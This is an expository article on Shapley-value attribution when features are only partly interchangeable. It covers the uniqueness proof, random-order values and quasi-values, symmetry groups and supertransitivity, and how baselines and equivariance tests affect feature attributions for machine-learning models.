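# Shapley-style attribution when features are only partly interchangeable: when is the answer unique?

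## The Shapley value and what its symmetry axiom requires

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a jointly produced total among the players who produced it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the study of what sets of players can achieve together. Economists have since used it to share costs and profits and to measure voting power, and machine-learning researchers use it to explain models. In that setting, the players may be a black-box model's input features, training examples or internal components, and each receives a number for its part in an outcome such as a prediction (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*).

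The usual argument for the Shapley value is Shapley's proof that it is the only rule that satisfies a few conditions, or axioms. One of these axioms, symmetry, requires that the players' names make no difference to the result. When the players are features of a model, this requirement is often stronger than anyone can justify. Two copies of the same measurement are interchangeable, but a person's age and postcode may not be, and a cause and its effect arguably are not. The question is whether the axioms still determine a unique answer if the rule has to respect only some exchanges of players.

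When features are only partly interchangeable, the attribution is almost never unique. In *Symmetries of Quasi-Values*, Kubena and Franck (2012) worked out exactly which sets of permutations are enough to make it unique: the set of all permutations, the set of even permutations (given at least four players), and one exceptional case with six players. In every other case, infinitely many rules satisfy the axioms, so anyone who wants a single attribution has to supply a further reason for choosing it.

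### Games, credits and the four axioms

A coalition is any set of players. A cooperative game, or game, is a function v that assigns every coalition S a number v(S), called its worth, with the empty coalition worth 0. When the players are features, S is the set of features taken as present while the rest are absent or replaced, and v(S) is typically how far the model's output moves from some baseline. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S without i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the worth that i adds by joining.

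A value is a rule that turns any game into one credit per player. Write φ_i(v) for the credit of player i in the game v, and N for the coalition of all n players. The four axioms, in the form that Kubena and Franck use, are these:

1. Linearity: the credits for a sum of two games are the sums of the credits for each, and multiplying a game by a number multiplies the credits by that number.
2. Null player: a player whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero gets zero.
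3. Efficiency: the credits add up to v(N).
4. Symmetry: relabelling the players of a game relabels the credits in the same way and changes nothing else.

Shapley used three axioms. In the version in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, a single condition replaces both efficiency and the null-player axiom. It requires that if only the members of T ever affect the worth of a coalition, their credits add up to v(T). The four-part list has the advantage that its axioms are independent, meaning that for each axiom, some value violates it and satisfies the other three.

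Suppose a model estimates monthly rent from floor area and district, and worth is measured in euros above the average rent. Floor area alone is worth 40, district alone 20, and the two together 120. If floor area is added first, it contributes 40 and district then contributes 80. If district is added first, it contributes 20 and floor area then contributes 100. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, so floor area gets 70 and district gets 50. Of the total of 120, 60 euros appear only when both features are present, and the Shapley value splits those 60 equally.

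### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The proof breaks a game into pieces so simple that the axioms settle each piece. For a non-empty coalition R, the unanimity game u_R gives worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of R and worth 0 to every other. There are 2^n − 1 such games, and Shapley showed that every game is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way:

v = Σ Δ_R · u_R, summed over all non-empty coalitions R.

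The weight Δ_R is the Harsanyi dividend of R, after the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced it in 1959. It is the part of R's worth that R's smaller subsets do not already account for. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, sets out the recursion. The dividend of a single player is that player's own worth. For any larger coalition, subtract the dividends of all its smaller non-empty subsets from its worth. A pair thus has the dividend v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}), and for three players the recursion gives

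v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2}) − v({1,3}) − v({2,3}) + v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}).

In general, Δ_R is the sum of (−1)^(|R|−|T|) · v(T) over all subsets T of R, where |R| is the number of players in R. The rent model has dividends of 40 for floor area, 20 for district and 60 for the pair. Dividends can be negative. If two features carry the same information, and either one alone moves the output by 10 but both together still move it by only 10, the pair has a dividend of −10.

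Suppose a value φ satisfies the four axioms. By linearity, φ_i(v) is the sum of Δ_R · φ_i(u_R) over all R, so the credits in the unanimity games determine the credits in every game. In the game u_R, a player outside R never changes the worth of any coalition, so the null-player axiom gives that player zero. The full set of players is worth 1, so by efficiency the credits inside R add up to 1.

It remains to divide that 1. Swap two members of R. A coalition contains all of R after the swap exactly when it did before, so the swap leaves the game u_R unchanged. By symmetry it must leave the credits unchanged as well, which is possible only if the two swapped players have equal credit. This holds for any two members of R, so each of them gets 1/|R|, and

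φ_i(v) = Σ Δ_R / |R|, summed over all coalitions R that contain i.

The Shapley value splits each coalition's dividend equally among its members. This formula satisfies all four axioms because dividends are linear in the game, a null player belongs only to coalitions with zero dividend, the dividends of all coalitions add up to v(N), and relabelling the players relabels the dividends in the same way. This completes the proof.

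This argument uses symmetry only to divide the dividend equally among the members of R. Without symmetry, they may share it in any proportions that sum to 1, and the proportions may change from one coalition to the next. In the rent example, floor area could get 40 + 60a and district 20 + 60(1 − a), for any real number a.

### Random orders, and what remains without symmetry

The averaging over arrival orders in the rent example works for any number of players. Let the players arrive one at a time, in an order drawn uniformly from the n! possible ones, and pay each player the worth it adds on arrival. If P is the set of players who arrive before i, then

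φ_i(v) = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all n! orders.

If we group the orders by the coalition S that precedes i, the marginal contribution of i to S gets the weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. Most papers write the Shapley value in this form. It agrees with the dividend formula because the worth in u_R rises from 0 to 1 when the last member of R arrives, and each of the |R| members is equally likely to be last in a uniformly random order, so each receives 1/|R|.

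Linearity, efficiency and the null-player axiom still hold if the orders are not equally likely. The added worths along any single order sum to v(N), and a null player adds nothing, so any weighted average over orders satisfies all three axioms. A random-order value is each player's expected added worth under some fixed distribution of orders. Machine-learning papers call such rules asymmetric Shapley values when the distribution is chosen deliberately, usually to be non-uniform. Under a random-order value, player i's share of the dividend of R is the probability that i arrives last among the members of R.

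Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, examined what each of Shapley's axioms contributes and proved the converse, that any value satisfying linearity, the dummy axiom, efficiency and monotonicity must be a random-order value. Under the dummy axiom, a player who adds exactly its solo worth to every coalition receives that worth. Given linearity and efficiency, this already follows from the null-player axiom. Monotonicity in Weber's sense means that no credit is negative in a game where extra players never lower the worth, as Khmelnitskaya (1999) explains in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*. Replacing symmetry with monotonicity in Shapley's theorem therefore gives Weber's theorem.

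Other axioms lead to the same set of rules. Khmelnitskaya drops linearity and assumes instead that a player's credit depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. With at least three players, this assumption together with efficiency, monotonicity and the null-player axiom again yields exactly the random-order values. *Shapley-like values without symmetry* (Clark and Montgomery-Smith, 2018) keeps linearity and efficiency and adds a condition called reasonableness. This condition requires that, in a game where extra players never lower the worth, each credit lie between the player's smallest and largest marginal contribution. The rules that satisfy all three conditions are the mixtures of the n! rules that each use one fixed order. The random-order values therefore don't depend on one particular choice of axioms, but there are many of them. The weaker symmetry axiom in *Graph Value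 for Cooperative Games*, a paper on players linked in a network, also leaves a convex set of values, and singling out one of them will in most cases mean specifying a particular random ordering.

Monotonicity is optional too. Gilboa and Monderer (1991), in *Quasi-values on Sub-spaces of Games*, call a rule a quasi-value if it satisfies all of Shapley's axioms with the possible exception of symmetry. Kubena and Franck take this to mean only linearity, efficiency and the null-player axiom. Such a rule is still a weighted sum over orders with weights that add up to 1, but some weights may be negative. If the order with district first has a weight of 2 and the order with floor area first has a weight of −1, floor area gets 2 × 100 − 40 = 160 euros and district gets 2 × 20 − 80 = −40. These sum to 120, so efficiency holds. But district never lowers the estimate in this model, so a negative credit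 would be very hard to defend.

Definitions vary in the literature. Dehez, following Weber, uses "quasi-value" only for rules with non-negative weights, and Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, includes non-negativity in the definition of a value. The theorem about partial symmetry concerns quasi-values in the wider sense, which allows negative weights.

### Two conditions that share the name symmetry

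Mathematicians use the word symmetry for two different conditions. The axiom in the list above concerns relabelling. For a permutation π of the players, let π·v be the game in which the coalition π(S) has the worth that S has in v. Relabelling symmetry relates credits in these two games by requiring that φ_π(i)(π·v) = φ_i(v) for every player i, every game v and every permutation π.

Clark and Montgomery-Smith state their symmetry axiom for a single game v. Players i and j are tied in v if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither, and the axiom requires tied players to get equal credit. "Equal treatment" is a clearer name for this condition.

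Relabelling symmetry implies equal treatment, because swapping two tied players leaves the game unchanged. The converse fails in general. For example, a rule could divide v(N) equally among all players whenever player 1 has a higher solo worth than player 2, and use the Shapley value otherwise. It gives tied players equal credit in every game, but the result depends on which player is numbered 1. This rule violates linearity and the null-player axiom, and any such example must violate at least one of the other three axioms. All members of R are tied in u_R, so equal treatment and those three axioms together force an equal split of every dividend. This gives the Shapley value, which also satisfies relabelling symmetry.

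Shapley's theorem therefore holds with either condition, but the choice between them can matter in other settings. *Joint Shapley values* (2021) extends the theory from single features to sets of features, where the two conditions are not interchangeable because each imposes restrictions that the other does not.

Equal treatment is a stronger demand than it sounds, because it affects attributions even in models where no features tie. In the rent model, floor area is worth 40 alone and district 20, so the two are not tied. But the 60 euros were split equally because the axiom was applied to the unanimity game, in which the two features do tie. Anyone who thinks most of the 60 should go to floor area has to reject equal treatment in that unanimity game, even if no two features ever tie in the model itself. Keeping equal treatment for all ties in all games means keeping the Shapley value. The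 coherent way to ask for less is to impose relabelling symmetry only for the permutations one can justify.

### The complaint that a model supplies only one game

An obvious objection is that a user has one model and one prediction, and hence one game v, while the proof relies on unanimity games that no model produced. Why should the credits a rule assigns in those games constrain the credits it assigns in v?

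Neyman (1989) gave the best available reply in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*. To characterise the Shapley value of a given game v, it is enough to apply the axioms to the games built from v and its subgames by addition and subtraction. We can see why by using dividends. For a coalition T, the subgame v_T is the game in which players outside T contribute nothing, so v_T(S) = v(S ∩ T). For a model, this is the same game with the features outside T permanently removed. The sum of the games (−1)^(|R|−|T|) · v_T over all subsets T of R is the game Δ_R · u_R, because the terms cancel in pairs to give 0 if a coalition S lacks some member of R, and they add up to Δ_R if S contains all of R. The steps of the uniqueness proof apply directly to this game.

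In the rent example, the construction subtracts the game with floor area only and the game with district only from the full game. This leaves a game that is worth 60 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, and that is derived entirely from the user's own model.

This answers most of the complaint, but the user still has to accept that credits should add up across masked versions of the model and that the 60 euros belong equally to both features. A critic could reject these substantive assumptions, but they concern how this model's features interact, so people can discuss them without imagining other models.

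Whether Shapley's axioms determine a unique value depends on which class of games they cover. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975) gives a simple proof of uniqueness for the class of all games, and a procedure that extends the proof to certain smaller classes. On some other classes the axioms allow more than one value, and replacing one axiom with a variant restores uniqueness. Neyman's result shows that the original axioms do determine a unique value on the class of games generated from a single v.

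### Permutation groups, orbits and stabilisers with three players

Kubena and Franck note that if a quasi-value respects two permutations, it also respects the result of carrying out one after the other, and of undoing either. The permutations it respects therefore form a permutation group, so a user who wants to impose symmetry for only some permutations may have to accept others as well. With three features, a user who accepts the exchange of 1 with 2 and the exchange of 2 with 3 has accepted all six permutations, because those two swaps generate the rest.

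The orbit of a player under a group G is the set of players that permutations in G can carry it to. The stabiliser of a coalition R is the set of permutations in G that map R onto itself, whether or not they move players around inside it. Stabilisers matter because the symmetry step in the uniqueness proof relied on permutations that leave u_R unchanged, which are the ones that map R onto itself. The members of R have to share their dividend equally only if the stabiliser of R can carry any one of them to any other.

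The six permutations of three players are the identity (which moves nobody), three swaps and two rotations. They form four groups, if groups that differ only in which two players are swapped count as the same.

| Group | Orbits of the players | Equal split in {1,2}? | Equal split in {1,3} and {2,3}? | Equal split in {1,2,3}? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity only | {1}, {2}, {3} | Not forced | Not forced | Not forced |
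| Identity and the swap of 1 and 2 | {1,2}, {3} | Forced | Not forced | Forced between 1 and 2 only |
| Identity and both rotations | {1,2,3} | Not forced | Not forced | Forced |
| All six permutations | {1,2,3} | Forced | Forced | Forced |

Symmetry under the rotations does not force the Shapley value, even though they can carry any player to any other and so place all three in one orbit. The rotation that takes 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 moves the coalition {1,2} to {2,3}, and the other rotation moves it to {1,3}. The stabiliser of {1,2} therefore contains only the identity, so nothing in the group exchanges players 1 and 2 while keeping their coalition in place. Player 1 may take a share a of the dividend of {1,2} and player 2 the share 1 − a, provided that 2 and 3 divide the dividend of {2,3} in the same proportions, and 3 and 1 that of {1,3}. The Shapley value is the case a = 1/2. The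 one free number, a, matches Kubena and Franck's count for this group.

One member of this family comes from having the players arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, or 2, 3, 1, or 3, 1, 2, each with probability 1/3. Every player comes first, second and third equally often. But player 2 arrives after player 1 in two of the three orders, so in the unanimity game of {1,2} player 2 gets 2/3 and player 1 gets 1/3, although the two are tied. Reversing all three orders swaps the shares. If we also require monotonicity, a can still be anything from 1/3 to 2/3.

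## Defining the game and finding which features may be exchanged

To apply this to a model, a user has to know which permutations belong in the group. That depends on the game, which the trained model alone does not determine. A model f turns a complete input x into a number, but the worth v(S) requires an output when only the features in S are present. Most models cannot run with features missing, so the user has to choose what to put in their place.

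### Three ways to leave a feature out

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares the three usual answers. Each formula below gives the output for a coalition S. The value v(S) is that output minus the same formula's output for the empty coalition, so v(∅) = 0.

| Definition | Output for coalition S | What stands in for the absent features |
|---|---|---|
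| Fixed baseline | f(x_S, b_rest) | The entries of one chosen reference input b |
| Marginal | Average of f(x_S, B_rest) | Entries of a random background input B, drawn without regard to x |
| Conditional | Average of f(X) given X_S = x_S | Entries typical of inputs that agree with x on S |

The marginal and conditional definitions coincide when the features are statistically independent. In general they differ, and the choice between them can determine which features tie. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always agree in the data. The model is f = x1, so it ignores the second feature. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide. Under the marginal definition, fixing the second feature changes nothing, so the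 first feature gets the whole 1/2. Under the conditional definition, knowing either feature reveals the other, so each is worth 1/2 alone and the two together are still worth 1/2. The features tie, and the Shapley value gives each 1/4.

Janzing and his co-authors conclude that the marginal definition is the right one, because a program's inputs cause its output regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. Measuring an input's effect therefore means setting it by hand while the others vary as they normally do, which is what the marginal average computes. The usual objection is that this runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as (1, 0) in the example. The conditional definition avoids such combinations but requires estimating a conditional distribution for every coalition. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent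 releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for tree-based models, default to the marginal definition.

Estimating the conditional averages directly from data can create ties unrelated to the model. If no other example shares any feature value with x, fixing any one feature leaves x as the only matching example, so every non-empty coalition has the same worth and all features get equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi found a milder form of this problem with a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, yet the conditional method gave credit to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten credits identical.

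Other definitions lie between these. *RelShap* (2026) considers a linear model αx1 + βx2 in which x1 determines x2, and their means are 4.5 and 2.5. At the input (k, b), the marginal credits are α(k − 4.5) for x1 and β(b − 2.5) for x2. If the user instead fills in x2 from x1 whenever x1 is present, half of β(b − 2.5) moves from x2 to x1, although the model and the rule for dividing credit are unchanged.

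The marginal definition suits questions about what the program does with its inputs, and the conditional one suits questions about what information the features carry. Neither follows from Shapley's axioms, which apply only after the game is defined. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that an attribution has meaning only relative to such choices and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

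### A symmetric function with unequal credits

Even when a function treats two features identically, they can receive different credits. Sundararajan and Najmi's example is f = x1 + x2 at the input (2, 2). The features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. The first equals 2 with probability p, and the second with probability q. Each feature's credit is its value minus its mean, so the first gets 2 − (1 + p) = 1 − p and the second gets 1 − q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the credits are 0.1 and 0.9. Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional definitions give the same credits.

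Sundararajan and Najmi call this a violation of symmetry. The function is symmetric and the two entries are equal, so unequal credits may mislead a reader into thinking that the model treats the features differently. They prefer a fixed baseline. With the baseline (1, 1), each feature gets a credit of 1.

Janzing and colleagues, replying to an earlier version of the paper, see no violation. They argue that the credits explain why the output differs from its average, and an entry far from its mean contributes more to that difference. If the first entry were equal to its mean, it would contribute nothing. They also point out that the game is asymmetric, because the first feature alone gives an output of 2 + (1 + q) and the second alone gives 2 + (1 + p).

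Janzing and his co-authors are right about the axiom, because Shapley's symmetry condition concerns the game v, and the features are interchangeable in v only if p = q. But Sundararajan and Najmi's warning still holds, since nobody can tell from the credits whether f is symmetric without knowing the background distribution. They also note that, with random baselines, symmetry requires a distribution that is symmetric in the same features as f.

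A symmetry axiom can require equal credits for two features whenever exchanging them leaves the function unchanged, or only when the exchange also leaves the input unchanged. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) calls these strong and weak symmetry, and proves that strong symmetry conflicts with linearity, efficiency and zero credit for unused features. The proof uses step functions, but x1 + x2 also shows the conflict. For the input (5, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), efficiency and zero credit for unused features require the function x1 to give 5 to the first feature and the function x2 to give 1 to the second. Linearity then forces credits of 5 and 1 for the sum, but strong symmetry would require 3 and 3.

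### When a symmetry of the model becomes a symmetry of the game

Let π be a permutation of the features, and let πx be x with each entry moved from position i to position π(i). Suppose f(πz) = f(z) for every input z, and the baseline b satisfies πb = b.

Now compare the coalition S at the input x with the coalition π(S) at the input πx. The second case takes the entries of πx on π(S) and the entries of b elsewhere. Since π leaves b unchanged, this mixed input is exactly what we get by applying π to the mixed input for S at x. The function f gives the two the same output. Writing v_x for the game at input x, we have

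v_πx(π(S)) = v_x(S) for every coalition S.

In the notation of relabelling symmetry, v_πx = π·v_x, so any value that respects π gives feature π(i) at input πx the same credit that feature i has at x. This property is called equivariance.

When the background B is random, π may change individual draws as long as πB has the same distribution as B, because the averages are then equal. For the conditional definition, the data X must have the same distribution as πX.

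If πx = x as well, both sides of the equation refer to the same game, so v_x(π(S)) = v_x(S) for every S. The game is invariant under π, and a value that respects π must give i and π(i) equal credit. The example x1 + x2 shows how the conclusion weakens as the conditions fail:

| Background | Input | Credits | Effect of swapping the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, q = 0.1 | (2, 2) | 0.1 and 0.9 | The background changes, so nothing follows |
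| p = q = 0.5 | (2, 1) | 0.5 and −0.5 | The credits swap when the input does |
| p = q = 0.5 | (2, 2) | 0.5 and 0.5 | The game is unchanged and the features tie |

The conditions on f and on the background do not depend on the input, so they are the natural grounds for including π in the group G that a value has to respect. The condition πx = x then determines whether π forces any equal credits at input x.

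Equal contributions in one game are weaker evidence that two features are interchangeable. With f = 2x1 + x2, a baseline of (0, 0) and the input (1, 2), both features contribute 2, but changing either input value alone breaks the tie. The tie therefore doesn't justify requiring symmetry in other games.

Equal credit does not always imply a tie, either. If π swaps two features and leaves the rest alone, invariance means that the two features tie. But suppose four features form a ring and any rotation leaves the model unchanged. Neighbouring pairs may have a different worth from opposite pairs, so adding feature 1 to its neighbour, feature 2, may raise the worth more than adding feature 4, which is opposite feature 2. Features 1 and 4 then do not tie, yet a rotation-symmetric value gives all four features equal credit when their entries and baselines are equal.

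### Checking a proposed exchange

The derivation leads to a procedure:

1. List the relabellings that carry no information for the model, such as reordering the words for a model that only counts them. Add all compositions and inverses, and check that f gives the same output before and after each relabelling.
2. Apply each relabelling to the background data and compare the joint distributions, since equal means are not enough. Adding every permuted copy of each background row makes the sample exactly invariant, but it also changes the question and may introduce unrealistic rows.
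3. Check whether the relabelling leaves the input x unchanged. If it does not, expect the credits to move with the input, and do not expect ties.
4. Draw coalitions S of every size and compare v(S) with v(π(S)). If 1% of the coalitions in the sampling distribution violate the equality, 300 independent draws miss all of them only about 5% of the time.

Step 1 concerns the model's inputs, which may omit information an expert has. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Tao and Tan, 2026) studies networks that predict whether a molecule causes mutations. One network received the atoms and their connections but not the bond types, so it could not distinguish the two oxygen atoms of a nitro group. Chemists can distinguish them when they draw the bonds as single and double. On average, 16.2% of a molecule's bonds belonged to an orbit that a chemist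 would split.

A model may not use the extra information it is given. A network that took bond types as input distinguished 99.7% of the affected atom pairs in one dataset but only 13.9% in a larger one. The user therefore has to test the trained model to find out which exchanges leave its output unchanged, because the list of inputs is not enough to determine this.

In practice, many of the values compared in step 4 will be close but not equal. The gap between the Shapley credits of two features i and j is a weighted average of the differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over all coalitions S that contain neither. If no difference is larger than ε, the credits differ by at most ε, but another quasi-value could still divide the pair's shared dividends very unevenly.

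The gaps in near-ties can also add up. If features 1 and 2 tie to within ε, and so do 2 and 3, then 1 and 3 may differ by as much as 2ε. A permutation group cannot represent this larger gap, because any group that contains the swaps of 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 also contains the swap of 1 with 3, and treats all three as equally valid. It is better to impose only the exchanges that the first two steps justify and to report the remaining near-ties as measured gaps.

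Analysts should not rank features whose difference in attribution is within the estimation error. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with two features whose coefficients differed by 0.10. Their order flipped at a rate of 0.479 under one form of SHAP, the most common family of Shapley-based methods, and 0.337 under another, compared with 0.5 for random ordering.

### Scoring explanations for equivariance

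The standard test of whether explanations follow a model's symmetries comes from Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. They take a model whose output does not change under a known group G and an explanation method e that gives every input entry a score. For each π in G, they compare the explanation of the permuted input with the permuted explanation of the original:

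Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ cos(e(πx), π e(x)), summed over all π in G.

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. A score of 1 means the credits move exactly as the input does, up to scale.

Crabbé and van der Schaar applied the test to heartbeat recordings, molecules, three-dimensional point clouds, film reviews and images, using 433 to 1,000 test examples per dataset. The groups included time shifts for the heartbeats and all reorderings of the 1,000 points in a cloud. When a group was too large to go through every permutation, they sampled 50 per example.

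They proved that two families of methods are equivariant if the group only permutes input entries and leaves the baseline unchanged. One family adds up gradients along the line from the baseline to the input, as Integrated Gradients does. The other replaces entries with their baseline values. Permuting entries leaves an all-zero baseline unchanged, and these methods scored 1 or close to it on the exactly invariant models.

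Gradient SHAP, which estimates credits from gradients at randomly chosen points, did not. In five examples of clothing images that Crabbé and van der Schaar selected to illustrate the failure, its similarity scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, although the model's prediction hardly changed. They attribute the failure to the random baseline, which need not be invariant. However, the derivation above shows that an invariant baseline distribution is enough to make the exact average equivariant, and they note that averaging Integrated Gradients over baselines can preserve equivariance. An asymmetric background breaks equivariance outright, and even a symmetric one can leave sampling error when the method uses few draws.

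The guarantees also weaken if the model is only approximately invariant. On CINIC-10 images, with a network designed to be nearly insensitive to rotations and reflections, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.87, the related method DeepLift 0.85 and Gradient SHAP 0.81. As such networks trained, their predictions remained almost invariant, but their gradients lost equivariance.

Shapley credits computed from worths are less exposed to this problem because they depend on outputs, not slopes. With an invariant background, if permuting an input never changes the output by more than ε, each marginal contribution, and therefore each credit, changes by at most 2ε. But the ε bound must hold on the mixed inputs that the game uses, and a model that is nearly invariant on ordinary images may behave differently when half their pixels are replaced.

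### Averaging over the group

If a method fails the test, Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest averaging its explanations over all permuted versions of the input. The average, (1/|G|) Σ e(πx), stays the same when the input is permuted. They tried this only on methods that detect whether a human concept, such as "shoe", is present in an input. Invariance rose steadily with the number of permutations in the average and became perfect when the average covered the whole group.

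For feature credits the formula needs one change, because the credits should move with the input. Averaging the credits of a heartbeat recording over all shifts in time would give every moment the same score, at least for a method that was already equivariant. The remedy is to map each explanation back to the original positions first:

ē(x) = (1/|G|) Σ π⁻¹ e(πx), summed over all π in G.

This average is exactly equivariant. If we replace x with σx for some σ in G, the products πσ still range over all of G, so the sum contains the same terms as before, each moved by σ. The average also preserves efficiency when f and the baseline are invariant, because the attributions in every explanation then add up to the same total.

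Recent methods for images use this idea with small transformations. *DAVE* (2026) averages attributions for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, over slightly transformed copies of the image. *Playing the network backward* (2026) averages 50 explanations of randomly transformed images, after mapping each explanation back to the original image. It uses flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 5% of the image. Such transformations do not form a group, because two rotations of 10 degrees combine into one of 20, which is outside the allowed range. The argument for exact equivariance therefore fails, and *Playing the network backward* offers the average only as optional smoothing.

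Averaging changes the explanation but not the model. If the model relies on different evidence after a rotation, an averaged explanation may hide this. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) instead makes equivariance of attributions part of the training objective, so that the model learns to use corresponding evidence in the transformed images. Crabbé and van der Schaar also prefer methods that are robust by design over methods repaired by averaging.

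### Consistent explanations need not be unique

Xu and colleagues treat equivariance as a constraint that forces exact ties. If a relabelling π of a molecule's atoms preserves all the atoms and connections that the network takes as input, then πx = x, and an equivariant method must give the exchanged parts equal scores. Such relabellings exist for 93.4% of the 4,337 molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset.

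But users usually see only the k highest-scoring bonds, and the cut-off can split a tie. Xu, Tao and Tan examined 25 molecules that each had two interchangeable nitro groups. Integrated Gradients gave the two groups equal total scores in every molecule, but in 6 of the 25 a report of the top ten bonds included only one of the groups. Which group it included depended on the order in which the software stored the bonds. The 24% rate is uncertain with so few molecules (the interval runs from 11.5% to 43.4%), but in all six cases the other group worked equally well in the model.

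Repeating the calculation does not reveal this arbitrariness. Breaking ties by storage order gave the same report every time, so it scored perfectly on stability, while choosing at random among the alternatives scored 0.80. Xu, Tao and Tan recommend reporting whole orbits, which added an average of 0.43 bonds per molecule. This shows readers that the model does not distinguish the alternatives.

Many different attributions can likewise get a perfect equivariance score. Dividing v(N) equally among all features passes for every invariant model, even when some features have no effect on the output. More serious methods can also pass and still disagree. For f = (x1 + x2)³ with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi calculate that Integrated Gradients gives credits of 180 and 36, while the Shapley value of the baseline game gives 170 and 46. Swapping the input entries swaps the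 credits under both methods, so both pass. Integrated Gradients depends on the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input, which the game v does not include.

Values that satisfy linearity, efficiency and the null-player axiom can still disagree. When rotating three features leaves the model and the background unchanged, every rule in the earlier rotation-symmetric family passes the test, but only one is the Shapley value.

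## Testing whether a permutation group forces a single value

Once the user has chosen a group G of justified exchanges, G alone determines whether the axioms allow more than one value. A quasi-value is G-symmetric if relabelling the players by any permutation in G relabels their credits in the same way. The Shapley value is G-symmetric for every G because it is symmetric under all permutations. Kubena and Franck proved that it is the only G-symmetric quasi-value exactly when G is supertransitive, meaning that for every coalition R, the permutations in G that map R onto itself can take any member of R to any other.

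### The proof

The proof represents a quasi-value as a table with a row for each player i and a column for each non-empty coalition R. The entry a(i,R) is player i's credit in the unanimity game u_R, or equivalently i's share of the dividend of R. As in Shapley's proof, linearity means these entries determine the credits in every game, the null-player axiom makes a(i,R) zero whenever i is outside R, and efficiency makes each column sum to 1. G-symmetry also requires a(i,R) = a(g(i),g(R)) for every g in G, because relabelling the players by g turns u_R into the unanimity game of g(R).

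Conversely, any table that meets these conditions defines a G-symmetric quasi-value. The symmetry condition mostly links entries in different columns. It links two entries in the same column only when some g in G maps R onto itself and sends one entry's player to the other's.

If G is supertransitive, such a g exists for any two members of any coalition R. The entries for members of R are then all equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/|R|, which gives the Shapley value.

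If G is not supertransitive, the stabiliser of some coalition R splits R into at least two orbits. Let A be one of these orbits, with p members, and let B be the rest of R, with q members. For any real number t, give each member of A the share 1/|R| + t/p and each member of B the share 1/|R| − t/q. These shares add up to 1. Then copy them to every coalition g(R), giving player g(i) the share of player i, and leave all other columns at their Shapley values. If two permutations g and h carry R to the same coalition, they produce the same shares, because applying g and then the inverse of h maps R to itself, and so maps A to itself and B to itself. The result is a G-symmetric quasi-value for every t, and only t = 0 gives the Shapley value. A group therefore allows either one quasi-value or infinitely many.

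If reflections as well as rotations of the earlier four-feature ring leave the model unchanged, any two features can change places. A reflection exchanges neighbours, and a half-turn exchanges opposites. But a relabelling that maps {1,2,3} onto itself must keep feature 4 in place, and therefore also its opposite, feature 2, so it can exchange only 1 and 3. Feature 2 can therefore receive any share m of the triple's dividend, leaving (1 − m)/2 each for 1 and 3, as long as the other three triples follow the same pattern. The Shapley value has m = 1/3.

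### Which groups are supertransitive

Kubena and Franck found that only these groups are supertransitive:

1. all permutations of the players, for any number of players;
2. the even permutations, for four or more players;
3. one exceptional group of 120 permutations of six players.

The first step of the proof is to show that a supertransitive group can carry any coalition to any other of the same size. Consider two coalitions that differ in one member, B ∪ {i} and B ∪ {j}. Some permutation in G maps B ∪ {i,j} onto itself and takes j to i, so it must take the remaining members, B ∪ {i}, to B ∪ {j}. Changing one member at a time connects any two coalitions of equal size.

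Mathematicians call a group with this weaker property set-transitive. The idea goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who discussed how symmetric a game can be. In a game that is invariant under a set-transitive group, a coalition's worth depends only on its size. Beaumont and Peterson's *Set-Transitive Permutation Groups* (1955) lists all such groups. Apart from the groups of all permutations and of even permutations, there are only four, up to renaming the players.

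Their argument uses a prime p between (n + 1)/2 and 2n/3. When such a prime exists, a set-transitive group on n players contains a permutation that moves p players in a single cycle and fixes the others. By a classical theorem, the group can also carry any ordered list of n − p + 1 players to any other such list. This length exceeds n/3 + 1, the limit for a group that lacks some even permutations, so the group must contain all of them. Such a prime exists for every n ≥ 26, and Beaumont and Peterson checked the smaller cases until only five, six and nine players remained.

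A divisibility test then eliminates three of the four exceptions. If the stabiliser of a coalition with k members can move one member to each of the k places, its order (the number of permutations in it) is a multiple of k. The order of G is a multiple of the stabiliser's order, so it is also a multiple of k. This applies to every k from 1 to n, so the order of G must be divisible by the least common multiple of the integers from 1 to n.

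| Group | Players | Order | Least common multiple of 1 to n | Supertransitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even permutations | 3 | 3 | 6 | No |
| Even permutations | 4 | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| First exception | 5 | 20 | 60 | No |
| Second exception | 6 | 120 | 60 | Yes |
| Third exception | 9 | 504 | 2,520 | No |
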